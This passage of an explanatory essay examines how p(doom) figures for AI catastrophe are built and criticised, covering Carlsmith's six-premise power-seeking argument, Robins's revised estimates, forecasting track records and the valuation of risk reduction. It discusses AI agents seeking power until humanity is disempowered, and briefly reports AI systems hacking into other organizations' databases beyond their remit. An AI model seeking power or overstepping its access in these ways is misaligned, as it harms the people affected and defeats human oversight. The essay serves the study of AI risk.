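Joseph Carlsmith worked through such a chain in detail in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), while at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funded work on AI risk. He estimated the chance that humanity permanently loses power by 2070 to AI systems it can't control. He had in mind AI agents that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. They would also make and carry out plans, based on an accurate understanding of what they could do with power over people.

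Imagine 1,000 possible futures. On Carlsmith's figures, it becomes possible and affordable to build such agents by 2070 in 650 of them. In 520, there are also strong incentives to build them. In 208, it is also much harder to build safe agents than unsafe ones that look good enough to use. In 135, some of the unsafe agents then seek power in ways that do enormous damage, for which Carlsmith suggests a threshold of $1 trillion. In 54, this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power, and in 51 that loss is an existential catastrophe. As a product:

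0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%.

The two 40% figures lower the product the most. Carlsmith was unsure how hard it would be to train away power-seeking, and he expected ordinary testing to catch many problems before release. He also noted that $1 trillion is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so AI systems could do that much damage and still be far from disempowering everyone. He admitted that he had not thought much about the 95% figure.

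The table shows what happens to the 5.1% when one premise moves by ten percentage points and the others stay put.

| Premise | Carlsmith's figure | Product if 10 points lower | Product if 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI agents become feasible | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than tempting unsafe ones | 40% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
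| Some seek power and do great damage | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| This disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 4.6% | 5.4% (at 100%) |
| All six together | | 1.6% | 12.7% |

Each modest change has little effect alone, but six in the same direction produce a nearly eightfold range. When Carlsmith used his own low and high figures, he got about 1% and 40%. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

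In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, without giving a reason. Expecting powerful AI sooner can't explain the increase alone, because even certainty about the first premise would only bring the product to 7.9% if his other figures stayed the same. He must have also raised his probabilities for other premises or given more weight to scenarios outside the chain. In a later essay, he observed that many people become much more worried about AI after trying a new model such as GPT-4, which makes sense if they hadn't expected AI to improve so soon. Something similar may have happened to him, but this is a guess.

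Another way to handle the uncertainty is to give each step a range. Bates did this in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay contest entry, and arrived at a best estimate of about 1.6%. Bates warned that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty about each step is very large. Suppose there are three steps, and the right probability for each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. If the three uncertainties are unrelated, the average product is 12.5%, yet half of the possible combinations give less than 1%. The average comes mostly from the one combination in eight in which all three steps are at 90%. Bates is right that the typical case is much safer than the average, but an expected value calculation has to use the average.

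### When the number of steps drives the answer

People are reluctant to put very high probabilities on claims about the future. If they never give a step more than 90%, a chain of ten steps can't come out above 35%, and a chain of twenty can't come out above about 12%. A writer could therefore make almost any event look improbable by dividing it into enough steps. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI risk for decades, calls this the multiple stage fallacy. In a correct calculation, splitting a step doesn't change the product, because the new steps have higher probabilities. A step with a probability of 90% might become two steps of about 95% each.

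Treating the steps as independent also makes the answer too low when they tend to happen together. Suppose a company's safety test misses a dangerous AI system 20% of the time, and so does a regulator's. Multiplying the two gives a 4% chance that the system passes both. But if the regulator uses the same kind of test, a dangerous system that passes the company's test will probably pass the regulator's too, and the true chance could be close to 20%.

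Carlsmith knew of this problem and thought it hard to avoid. To judge his fifth premise properly, a reader has to imagine a world where AI agents have already sought power and done $1 trillion of damage. Someone who still finds that world far-fetched may give the fifth premise a low probability because of doubts they have already counted in the third and fourth.

As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises and gave them 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. The shorter version should have given a probability at least as high as the longer one, because it doesn't require strong incentives to build the agents. It came out half a percentage point lower, but that difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. Carlsmith doubted that the check removed much bias, since he was already used to thinking in six steps. Shorter chains can also hide how many things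 need to happen.

*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that Carlsmith's framing pushes estimates down because it focuses on how a catastrophe would come about instead of how humanity would reach a state where one is extremely unlikely. Suppose lasting safety depends on five achievements, such as solving alignment and getting every developer to use the solution, and each has an 80% chance given the earlier ones. The chance of achieving all five is 33%, which leaves a 67% chance of falling short. Cautious probabilities for each step therefore raise the estimate of doom in this calculation, though they lower it when the steps lead to catastrophe. Falling short of lasting safety isn't yet a catastrophe, so the chances of catastrophe and lasting safety don't have to add up to 100%, but someone who estimates a 5% chance of catastrophe and a 67% chance of falling short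 should look for the reason for the gap.

### Adding separate routes to disaster

Carlsmith's 5% covers only disasters caused by AI that seeks power. He excluded cases in which AI gives the wrong people too much power, and cases in which badly designed AI causes a catastrophe without seeking power. Even within this scope, he called the result a lower bound, because some disasters don't need all six premises. For example, somebody might build the agents out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He suggested adding a percentage point or two for such cases. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum post that presented his work, asked for an estimate of the total risk from AI, since the figure for any one kind of risk depends on how its author defines it.

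A vivid story can push an estimate the other way, because added detail makes a scenario easier to picture but no more probable. The surveyed AI researchers may have made this mistake when they rated loss of control as more likely than AI catastrophe in general. Carlsmith had a similar doubt about his own argument, which felt to him like "a very specific way things could go".

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, offer a way to combine routes without counting anything twice. They consider three permanent outcomes: human extinction, a collapse of civilization from which people can't recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. Let E be the event that at least one of these happens, and C a catastrophe on the scale of civilization in which AI plays a part. Then

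P(E) = P(C) × P(E given C) + P(E without C).

The two terms can't overlap, because the catastrophe either happens or it doesn't. The second term, which is easy to forget, includes futures in which no disaster occurs but people gradually hand decisions to AI systems until they can no longer take them back.

Sienicki and Sienicki give no estimates, so these numbers are only an illustration. Suppose there is a 10% chance of the catastrophe. If it happens, there is a 10% chance of extinction, a 20% chance of irreversible collapse and a 25% chance of permanent loss of influence. Adding these gives 55%, but that counts some futures two or three times, since extinction also ends civilization and human influence. If every extinction is also a collapse, and every collapse also a loss of influence, the chance of at least one is only 25%. The first term is then 10% × 25% = 2.5%. With a 4% chance of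 a gradual, permanent loss without any catastrophe, the total is 6.5%. Adding up the three outcomes would have given a total of 9.5%, and leaving out the gradual route would have given 2.5%.

The causes of disaster can overlap too. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish AI that pursues the wrong goals, people who misuse it, failures inside organizations, and competition that rushes unsafe systems into use. If misuse leads to catastrophe in 4% of futures and wrong goals do so in 5%, and both contribute in 1%, together they account for 8%. Assuming the two causes were independent would put the overlap at 0.2% and the total at 8.8%. So wrongly assuming independence overstates the combined risk from several causes, although it understates the probability of a chain of steps.

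Looking at one factor alone can also mislead. Suppose better safeguards halve the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 5%, mostly by preventing disasters that humanity would have recovered from. The remaining catastrophes are worse on average, so the chance of a permanent outcome given a catastrophe might rise from 25% to 40%. The risk along this route still falls from 2.5% to 2%, but someone looking only at the second factor would think the situation had become worse.

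### From 3.38% to 17.42% in a year

Liam Robins, a mathematics student at George Washington University, published *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* in June 2025. He started from eleven claims drawn up by Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, who holds that anyone who doesn't expect AI to bring doom has to accept at least one of them. Robins merged two of the claims and gave no probability to the last, that worrying about AI doom is bad reasoning, which left nine figures. He changed several of those figures in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, published in August 2026.

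| Reassuring claim | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI won't outperform people at all significant mental tasks by 2040 | 15% | 5% |
| AI can't go far beyond human intelligence | 1% | 1% |
| AI won't be a physical threat | 1% | 1% |
| Intelligence brings moral goodness | 30% | 15% |
| People would spot and stop a misaligned AI | 20% | 30% |
| AI won't try to take over | 50%, soon cut to 25% | 25% |
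| People can solve the alignment of superintelligence | 20% | 20% |
| Peace follows once they solve it | 80% | 80% |
| A misaligned superintelligence would spare humanity | 1% | 1% |
| **Resulting probability of doom** | **30.6%, then 37.5%** | **42.2%** |

Robins's 42.2% is the sum of the probabilities of two routes, so the nine figures don't form a single chain. Misaligned AI that takes over accounts for 32.9 points. The other 9.3 points come from futures in which superhuman AI is harmless or under control but things go badly anyway, for example because a dictator controls it. Multiplying the chances that each of the nine claims is false would give only 6.6% for 2026.

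In 2025 Robins thought his result was far too high, so he multiplied it by 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters saw little danger, and by 0.6 because AI developers and senior officials seemed unworried. This reduced 37.5% to 3.38%. The 2.76% in the title came from applying the same discounts to the original 30.6%. As a reader pointed out, these discounts largely determined the answer. They multiply to 0.09, so even if the main calculation had given a 100% chance of doom, the final figure would have been 9%.

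Robins called the discounts Bayes factors, but a Bayes factor multiplies odds, not a probability. Applied to the odds, the same three factors would have turned 37.5% into 5.1%. In *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, a conversation Shapira published in July 2025, Robins weakened all three discounts on the spot, and his answer rose from 3% to 8%. Shapira objected that they could probably think of other factors that would push the number back up. Robins also said that his intuitive p(doom) was 3%, the same as his calculated one. He thought his intuition already reflected the three considerations, but the numbers would also match if he had chosen the discounts to fit his intuition.

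By August 2026 he had dropped two of the discounts. He now thought that warnings from leading scientists about their own field were a poor match for the failed prophecies of the past, and that he had been naive to take the silence of officials as reassurance. He kept some trust in the superforecasters, but replaced the multiplication with a weighted average. He gave 60% of the weight to their median of 0.88% and 40% to his own 42.22%:

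0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%.

Very little of the rise came from new evidence about AI. If Robins had applied his old discounts to his new 42.22%, he would have got 3.8%. The remaining 13.6 points came from the change of method. The result depends heavily on the 60% weight, which he called "largely arbitrary". A weight of 80% would have given 9.1%. Keeping the 60% but using a weighted geometric mean of odds would have given 4.9%. The two numbers in the average also describe different events. The superforecasters were estimating the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, while Robins's figure includes bad futures in which most people may survive. The decimals in 17.42% are arithmetically correct, but they don't show how well he knows the risk.

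### Disputing a premise

Other critics accept the multiplication but reject the inputs. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes two of Carlsmith's premises: that safe agents will be much harder to build than tempting unsafe ones, and that some unsafe ones will seek power in damaging ways. Both depend on instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will tend to seek it.

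Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Carlsmith's conclusion requires agents that want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Slight misalignment isn't enough, since an AI system that valued people drinking green tea a little too much would be misaligned but pose little threat.

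Thorstad also questions the evidence that AI systems will have such extreme goals. Much of it comes from very simple systems, such as an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, where keys were plentiful, collected keys and ignored the chests. Modern language models understand what people want far better. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

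The best reply is that Carlsmith's fourth premise only requires some of the deployed agents to seek power. Thorstad asks for an argument that a wide range of agents would seek power, but if many companies and governments run many different systems, a few dangerous ones might be enough. The cancer example is weak evidence about behaviour, because a system can give the right moral answer in conversation and still act differently when it has a task and the means to carry it out. Robins mentions AI systems that hacked into other organizations' databases and admitted that this was wrong, although he considers this fairly weak evidence too.

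This reply works better for the fourth premise than for the fifth. A few power-seeking agents could do $1 trillion of damage, but to disempower humanity they would also have to want that much power, or at least not mind taking it, and overcome everyone trying to stop them, perhaps including other AI systems. If Thorstad persuaded someone to lower the probability of the third premise to 10% and the fourth to 20%, without changing the others, their estimate would fall from 5% to 0.4%. But his argument doesn't show how far to lower these probabilities, because a premise can be true even if nobody has yet given a good argument for it.

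## Whether the estimates are reliable enough to use

A forecaster can follow these methods correctly and still end up far from the truth. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of extinction risk from AI are so unreliable that governments should disregard them. They don't object to such forecasts as an academic exercise, and they accept that companies and other private decision makers may find them helpful. But they think a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons, and that it shouldn't do so because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject.

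Their argument therefore applies to laws, such as a ban on releasing AI models openly, that burden people who may not share the lawmaker's estimate, but not to a mathematician's decision to volunteer for a safety institute.

### Induction, deduction and judgment

Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. One is induction, or counting similar cases, as a car insurer does with the past accidents of similar drivers. Forecasters call these cases a reference class. Choosing one always takes some judgment, but in car insurance the choice might change the estimate by only about 20%. For extinction by AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control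 of it.

Gold draws a similar contrast with the COVID pandemic, when epidemiologists could compare earlier outbreaks and reason from well-tested biological mechanisms. Some evidence suggests that the lack of precedents matters in practice. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study of 272 experts, participants disagreed more about risks without a historical record, such as misalignment, than about those with one, such as cybercrime.

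Probabilities can also be deduced from a theory, as they are for asteroids. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid wipe out a civilization, but they have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how much rarer the large ones are. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress or of how governments will handle it. Carlsmith had to supply each of the six probabilities in his chain of premises by judgment, although the chain looks like a deduction.

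Judgment is the only remaining basis for the estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The participants also wrote down their reasons, which Narayanan and Kapoor found no better than ordinary speculation. In one scenario, an AI cools the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally wipes out humanity.

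### The reply from Metaculus

A product manager at Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, pointed out in a published reply that forecasters often do useful work without a clear reference class. In December 2021, Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. Its users' combined forecast was 34% on December 15, 45% on January 28 and 70% on February 11, while commentators were publishing confident articles on both sides. Russia invaded on February 24.

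This is a good example of numbers helping people follow a confusing situation, but it is much weaker support for extinction forecasts. Forecasters could learn from many past invasions and military build-ups, new evidence arrived every day, and everyone knew the answer within weeks. One correct forecast also proves little, because the invasion is only about two-to-one evidence for someone who said 70% over someone who said 34%.

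The reply is stronger against Narayanan and Kapoor's own position. They write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, and that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. The first claim is a forecast about extinction from AI, and they don't estimate how much the risk would rise. A reader of their essay asked why, if nobody can estimate the risk, governments shouldn't also choose policies that would work well under a high risk.

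Narayanan and Kapoor discuss only the reasons that estimates of AI risk might be too high, because they think people who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden of proof. But this treats leaving developers alone as the neutral choice. If building advanced AI might kill people who never agreed to it, permitting it needs a justification too. Their argument shows that a government can't justify a ban just by citing someone's 10% estimate, but it doesn't show that the risk is small.

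### Why nobody can score an extinction forecast

Forecasters without a theory can still earn trust by being right often, as weather forecasters do. Researchers measure this with scores that reward honest forecasts, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) calls proper scoring rules. Two examples are the Brier score and the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

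Suppose that one person puts the chance of some event at 0.1% per trial, another puts it at 1%, and the event doesn't happen. The first person scores ln 0.999 = −0.0010, and the second scores ln 0.99 = −0.0101. The lower forecast did better, but only by 0.009. After n independent trials without the event, the evidence favours it by

(0.999 / 0.99)ⁿ to 1.

For the evidence to favour the lower forecast by 20 to 1, the number of trials without an event, n, has to be ln 20 / 0.00905, or about 330. If each trial is a year, that means waiting until the 2350s. A single event in that time would shift the evidence tenfold towards the higher forecast.

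Extinction forecasts cannot be tested against a series of outcomes because advanced AI will arrive only once. If it goes well, the evidence will favour a 0.1% forecast over a 1% forecast by only 1.009 to 1.

A good record on everyday questions also doesn't tell us much about how well someone estimates rare disasters. Under the Brier score, the two forecasters' scores differ by about 0.0001 on each trial where the rare event doesn't happen. If one says 40% and the other 50% for an ordinary event that doesn't happen, their scores differ by 0.09, as much as over about 900 of the rare-event trials. Someone could therefore have an excellent overall score while overestimating rare disasters tenfold.

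Narayanan and Kapoor make this point with a thought experiment. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event they forecast, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability, and the other does the same except that it reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. For a 95% chance that the truthful forecaster scores better, each would need to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score.

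These figures are so high partly because the two people forecast different events, so luck on ordinary questions obscures the difference between them. If they answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on events with a probability below 1%, and roughly 100,000 questions, including about 1,000 on rare events, would be enough under either rule. That is feasible for rare events that recur, such as equipment failures, so Narayanan and Kapoor overstate the problem when they call this kind of overestimation "empirically undetectable". The smaller requirement doesn't help with AI extinction, for which even 1,000 rare events are unavailable.

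A better scoring rule wouldn't solve the problem. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) describes one that is designed for events like earthquakes and treats "it happened" and "it didn't" differently. Under that rule, a 0.1% forecast beats a 1% forecast by 0.009 each time the event doesn't happen, almost the same margin as under the logarithmic score.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring pushes estimates up. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who says 0% about something that then happens gets an infinite penalty, so an uncertain forecaster has reason to report a higher number. But under a proper scoring rule, forecasters expect to score best by reporting the average of the probabilities they consider plausible, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Someone who is 90% sure that the risk is 0.1%, and otherwise thinks it is 10%, should report 1.09%. That is far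 above the 0.1% they consider most likely, but it is the correct input for an expected value calculation.

### What the track records show

The Forecasting Research Institute checked the 2022 tournament's short-run forecasts in September 2025, when 38 of its 172 questions had known answers, and published the main results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Participants had badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across this question and three on AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%.

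These four results are closer to one surprise, that language models improved very quickly, than to four independent ones. Each result alone favours the experts by between two and four to one. If the results were independent, together they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. Participants made the opposite error about green technology, which progressed more slowly than they expected.

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both groups clearly beat members of the public, but the typical participant did no better than a simple forecast of no change or a continued trend. This weakens the advice Narayanan and Kapoor gave a year earlier to prefer the superforecasters' low estimates if one has to use any.

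The institute also looked for a link between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about existential risk, and found almost none. Luck strongly affects anyone's score over 38 questions, so the institute could have missed a weak link. But for now, the tournament's results don't show that people who worry more about existential risk are better or worse forecasters than those who worry less.

Newer results confirm that most forecasters underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of progress with forecasts from several groups and from Todd himself. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. In December 2024, the median AI researcher in a survey expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics,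 such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

Most forecasters were right, however, that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on economic growth or employment. They misjudged AI's capabilities much more than its effects on the world, and an extinction forecast depends on both. Someone who learns they underestimated AI progress should usually raise their p(doom), but only by revising the steps that depend on capability, such as Carlsmith's first premise.

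### AI forecasters and the limits of short questions

AI models now have track records too. In July 2026 the institute reported, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. ForecastBench takes some questions from data series such as stock prices and others from prediction platforms. On the platform questions, a system by the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median, the first AI to do so. The institute warned that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and was extrapolating statistically from them.

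Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters and so has a stake in the result, also objected in *Not So Fast* that the humans had worked largely alone, although teams usually do better. It added that AI systems may be copying market prices, since forecasts by one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Dominus (2026) rechecked the scores in August and found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters' median, had clearly beaten the market price.

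A contest with up-to-date human forecasts supports the claim of parity. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters at Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within the range of chance. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points.

The more important limitation is the kind of question tested. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* observes that the questions with known answers are mostly short-term and have plenty of data. A calculation about AI catastrophe needs the probability of a rare event decades away, and an estimate of how much some action would change that probability.

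*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) discusses why this second task is harder. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on questions about how likely one thing is if another happens (conditional questions). Even a perfect answer may not show what effect an action would have. Suppose governments would pause AI development only after a terrifying accident. Catastrophe might then be more likely in worlds with a pause than in those without one, even if pausing always reduces the danger. To study whether AI can separate cause from correlation, the institute is using a strategy game, which it can replay from the same position with a single change.

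AI progress is also unusually hard to forecast. According to Alexander, in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters still gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. But AI models can also err in the other direction. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) tested them on quantities whose growth accelerates and may then suddenly stop, such as measles cases in an outbreak. More capable models made worse forecasts because they were more confident that the growth would continue and set their highest estimates too high. A model that predicts disaster by extrapolating AI capabilities could make the same mistake.

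Forecasters can at least test their views on smaller events. Harford notes that AIRO, the institute's set of AI-generated risk forecasts, also covers losses small enough for people to observe and learn from. If AI incidents keep causing far more damage than a forecaster predicted, people have reason to trust that forecaster less about larger ones. But they still won't know whether small disasters would lead to an enormous one or prompt governments to prevent it.

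### Whether companies exaggerate for gain

People also distrust the estimates because of who gives them. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander separates several versions of the suspicion that AI companies exaggerate the danger for gain. Companies might talk about extinction to distract from harms such as plagiarism, or because a product that could kill everyone sounds powerful enough to run a business. In the most popular version, they want regulation so strict that only a few big companies can comply.

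Alexander replies that people with nothing to sell are worried too. The 2024 survey of AI researchers found widespread concern among its respondents, most of whom were academics without company ties. Hinton left Google before campaigning about the danger. Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to promise not to criticise the company. Alexander also links to a 62-page record of a 2013 debate in which Amodei discussed the risk with Yudkowsky and others. At the time, Amodei didn't work in the technology industry and Anthropic didn't exist.

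This is convincing evidence that many of the warnings are sincere, but much weaker evidence that they are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people often enter AI research because they believe it can change the world, and then work among others who believe the same. In the AI safety community, a high p(doom) can also be a way to show commitment. People can be influenced in these ways without lying. Commercial interest doesn't always favour high numbers, since LeCun, who says he isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

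If a company would announce a 10% risk whatever its staff believed, its announcement is not evidence about the risk. A listener should ignore it and return to their previous estimate, without going below it. They would then have to rely on the arguments and on people who don't share the company's incentive.

### Whether numbers displace better discussion

Harford doubts that swapping p(doom) estimates is a good way to start serious conversations about AI, and his objection would hold even if every forecaster were honest. He compares much everyday forecasting to snack food, "addictive but hardly nutritious". He recalls a maker of mainframe computers whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power. Even a perfectly accurate forecast could have misled them, because they hadn't considered whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles.

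The usual defence of numbers is that vague words hide disagreement. The Metaculus reply cites an exercise in which 23 NATO officers interpreted phrases such as "almost certainly" in widely different ways. Narayanan and Kapoor unintentionally supply another example. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her views as techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15%, while they would reserve the label for a figure about a thousand times lower. They mention this to show that people interpret the same number very differently. But if Khan had only called herself an optimist, listeners might have thought she agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor.

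One podcast host who asks guests for their p(doom) reports that more than a third either dispute the question or give a figure such as 0.1%, far below the 10% to 90% that the host considers reasonable. The host found a debate between two guests about AI policy much clearer once one had said over 90% and the other under 0.1%. The host cares less about whether the right answer is 30% or 70%, and would support similar policies either way.

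Putting numbers on beliefs can also reveal contradictions between them. The Metaculus reply describes someone who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at one in a million and the chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day at 1%, but who would raise their extinction estimate to one in a thousand after such an attack. These estimates are inconsistent, because the chance of the attack followed by extinction would be 1% × 0.1%, or 1 in 100,000, which is already ten times their estimate for extinction by any route. The contradiction would be hard to notice if they had only said "negligible", "unlikely" and "more worried".

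Harford is right that a conversation about AI risk shouldn't stop at the number. Two people who both put the chance of catastrophe at 10% may want entirely different laws if one fears terrorists with AI and the other fears AI that nobody can control. But people who leave the numbers out can discuss regulation for hours without discovering that one of them thinks catastrophe is a thousand times more likely than the other does.

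### Ranges instead of single numbers

Someone who finds 10% too exact can give a range, such as 1% to 20%, which philosophers call an imprecise credence. If 50 of the 100 balls in an urn are red, the chance of drawing red is 50%. But someone who knows only that between 10 and 60 are red might refuse to name any figure more exact than "10% to 60%". Risk analysts do something similar. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) lists interval probabilities as one way to express uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends plotting a family of risk curves to show both how likely each level of harm is and how confident the analysts are.

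A person can make a decision with a range of probabilities by repeating the expected value calculation for each one. Suppose a safety measure would halve the risk of extinction and is worth its cost only if that risk is above 1%. Someone whose range is 2% to 20% should support the measure, and someone whose range is 0.01% to 0.5% should oppose it, because each range is entirely on one side of 1%. If the range is 0.1% to 10%, the calculation gives no answer, because part of the range is on each side.

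A very wide range of estimates can therefore still settle a decision. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. The two groups would disagree about this measure, but both would support it if it were cheap enough to be worthwhile at any risk above 0.05%. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to prefer policies that suit many estimates works well for inexpensive measures like this. A long halt to AI development would have enormous costs and perhaps enormous benefits, so people's ranges are much more likely to include estimates both above and below the risk at which it would be worthwhile.

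Ranges also bring back the problem they are meant to solve, because somebody has to choose their endpoints. Narrowing a range takes the same judgments that made the single number doubtful, and someone who refuses to make any would have to answer "0% to 100%", which is useless for almost every decision. No outcome could prove that answer wrong either, so ranges are harder to score than single forecasts. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) discusses the difficulty of extending proper scoring rules to ranges, and covers a proposal that depends on how much weight people give to the best and worst cases.

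When the range doesn't settle the decision, a person can weight the figures in it and take the average. Equal weights on 0.1%, 1% and 10% give 3.7%, which is high enough to justify the measure with the 1% threshold. But the average is again a single number, and it depends almost entirely on the weight given to 10%. A person who refuses to average needs another rule for choosing, or has to accept that their beliefs about the risk are consistent with either decision.

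## How much is at stake and what a small cut in risk is worth

Someone who has settled on a probability, or a range, still has to value what would be lost. Gowers counted the lives of people now alive. When governments decide how much to spend on road safety or clean air, they also convert lives into dollars to compare them with costs.

Governments put a monetary value on small cuts in the risk of death by using the value of a statistical life. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. It isn't the price at which any of them would agree to die. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, describe two ways of measuring it. Researchers can ask people what they would pay, or look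 at what people spend on bicycle helmets and how much extra employers pay for dangerous work. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

At $10 million, taking one percentage point off a person's risk of death is worth

0.01 × $10,000,000 = $100,000.

If cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth $100,000 to each person, it would be worth $34 trillion to 340 million Americans. The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, points out that $100,000 is more than a year of US economic output per person, about $85,000. He spreads that sum over the ten or twenty years in which the disaster might happen, and suggests that spending 5% to 10% of income a year could be appropriate. He compares this with the Covid pandemic, when Americans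 gave up about 4% of GDP facing a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, though he accepts that the analogy has many limits.

The price depends on what people can afford. According to Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones's paper, European estimates are about half as high as American ones, as are European incomes. Multiplying Gowers's eight million lives by the American figure therefore would not give the world's willingness to pay. The lower European estimates are no reason to think that a European's death is half as bad.

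### Where the extrapolation is doubtful

The $10 million figure comes from risks of around 1 in 10,000. A percentage point is 100 times larger, and the calculation assumes that people would pay 100 times as much to remove it. At Hubinger's 10%, the same rule implies that the average American would pay $1 million, or about twelve years of GDP per person, which most people could never raise. Each dollar they pay also leaves less for everything else, so the next one is harder to give up. Assuming that payments rise in proportion to risk works well for small risks, but it overstates what people could pay to remove large ones.

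Chevalier questions a different assumption, as does Lashkari in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*. Car accidents and Covid kill some people while others survive, so applying the prices people put on those risks to extinction assumes that losing everybody is exactly as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. Someone who cares about humanity's survival for its own sake will think the sum is too low, but Chevalier suspects that what people actually pay may imply it is too high.

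Chevalier's evidence is asteroid defence. By her estimate, the United States spent at most $3 billion to lower the chance that an asteroid wipes out its population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. That saves about 4,000 American lives in expectation, at a cost of at most $0.75 million each. Jones's model values a life ten years from now at about ten times as much. Her result depends on her guess that the programme halved the risk. Even if the result is roughly right, it may only show that governments spend too little. In a 2023 survey that she cites, only 9% of American adults thought that NASA shouldn't work on asteroid defence. She suggests that voters may find it hard to judge whether spending on such a small risk is adequate, and thinks this would be harder still for AI, because people dispute the probability itself.

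A price on deaths also leaves out disasters in which people survive. Many p(doom) estimates include a permanent loss of human power over the future, and Lashkari lists mass unemployment and the concentration of political power as other possible catastrophes. We can't infer what people would pay to avoid these outcomes from wage premiums for dangerous jobs.

### The break-even probability of a safety measure

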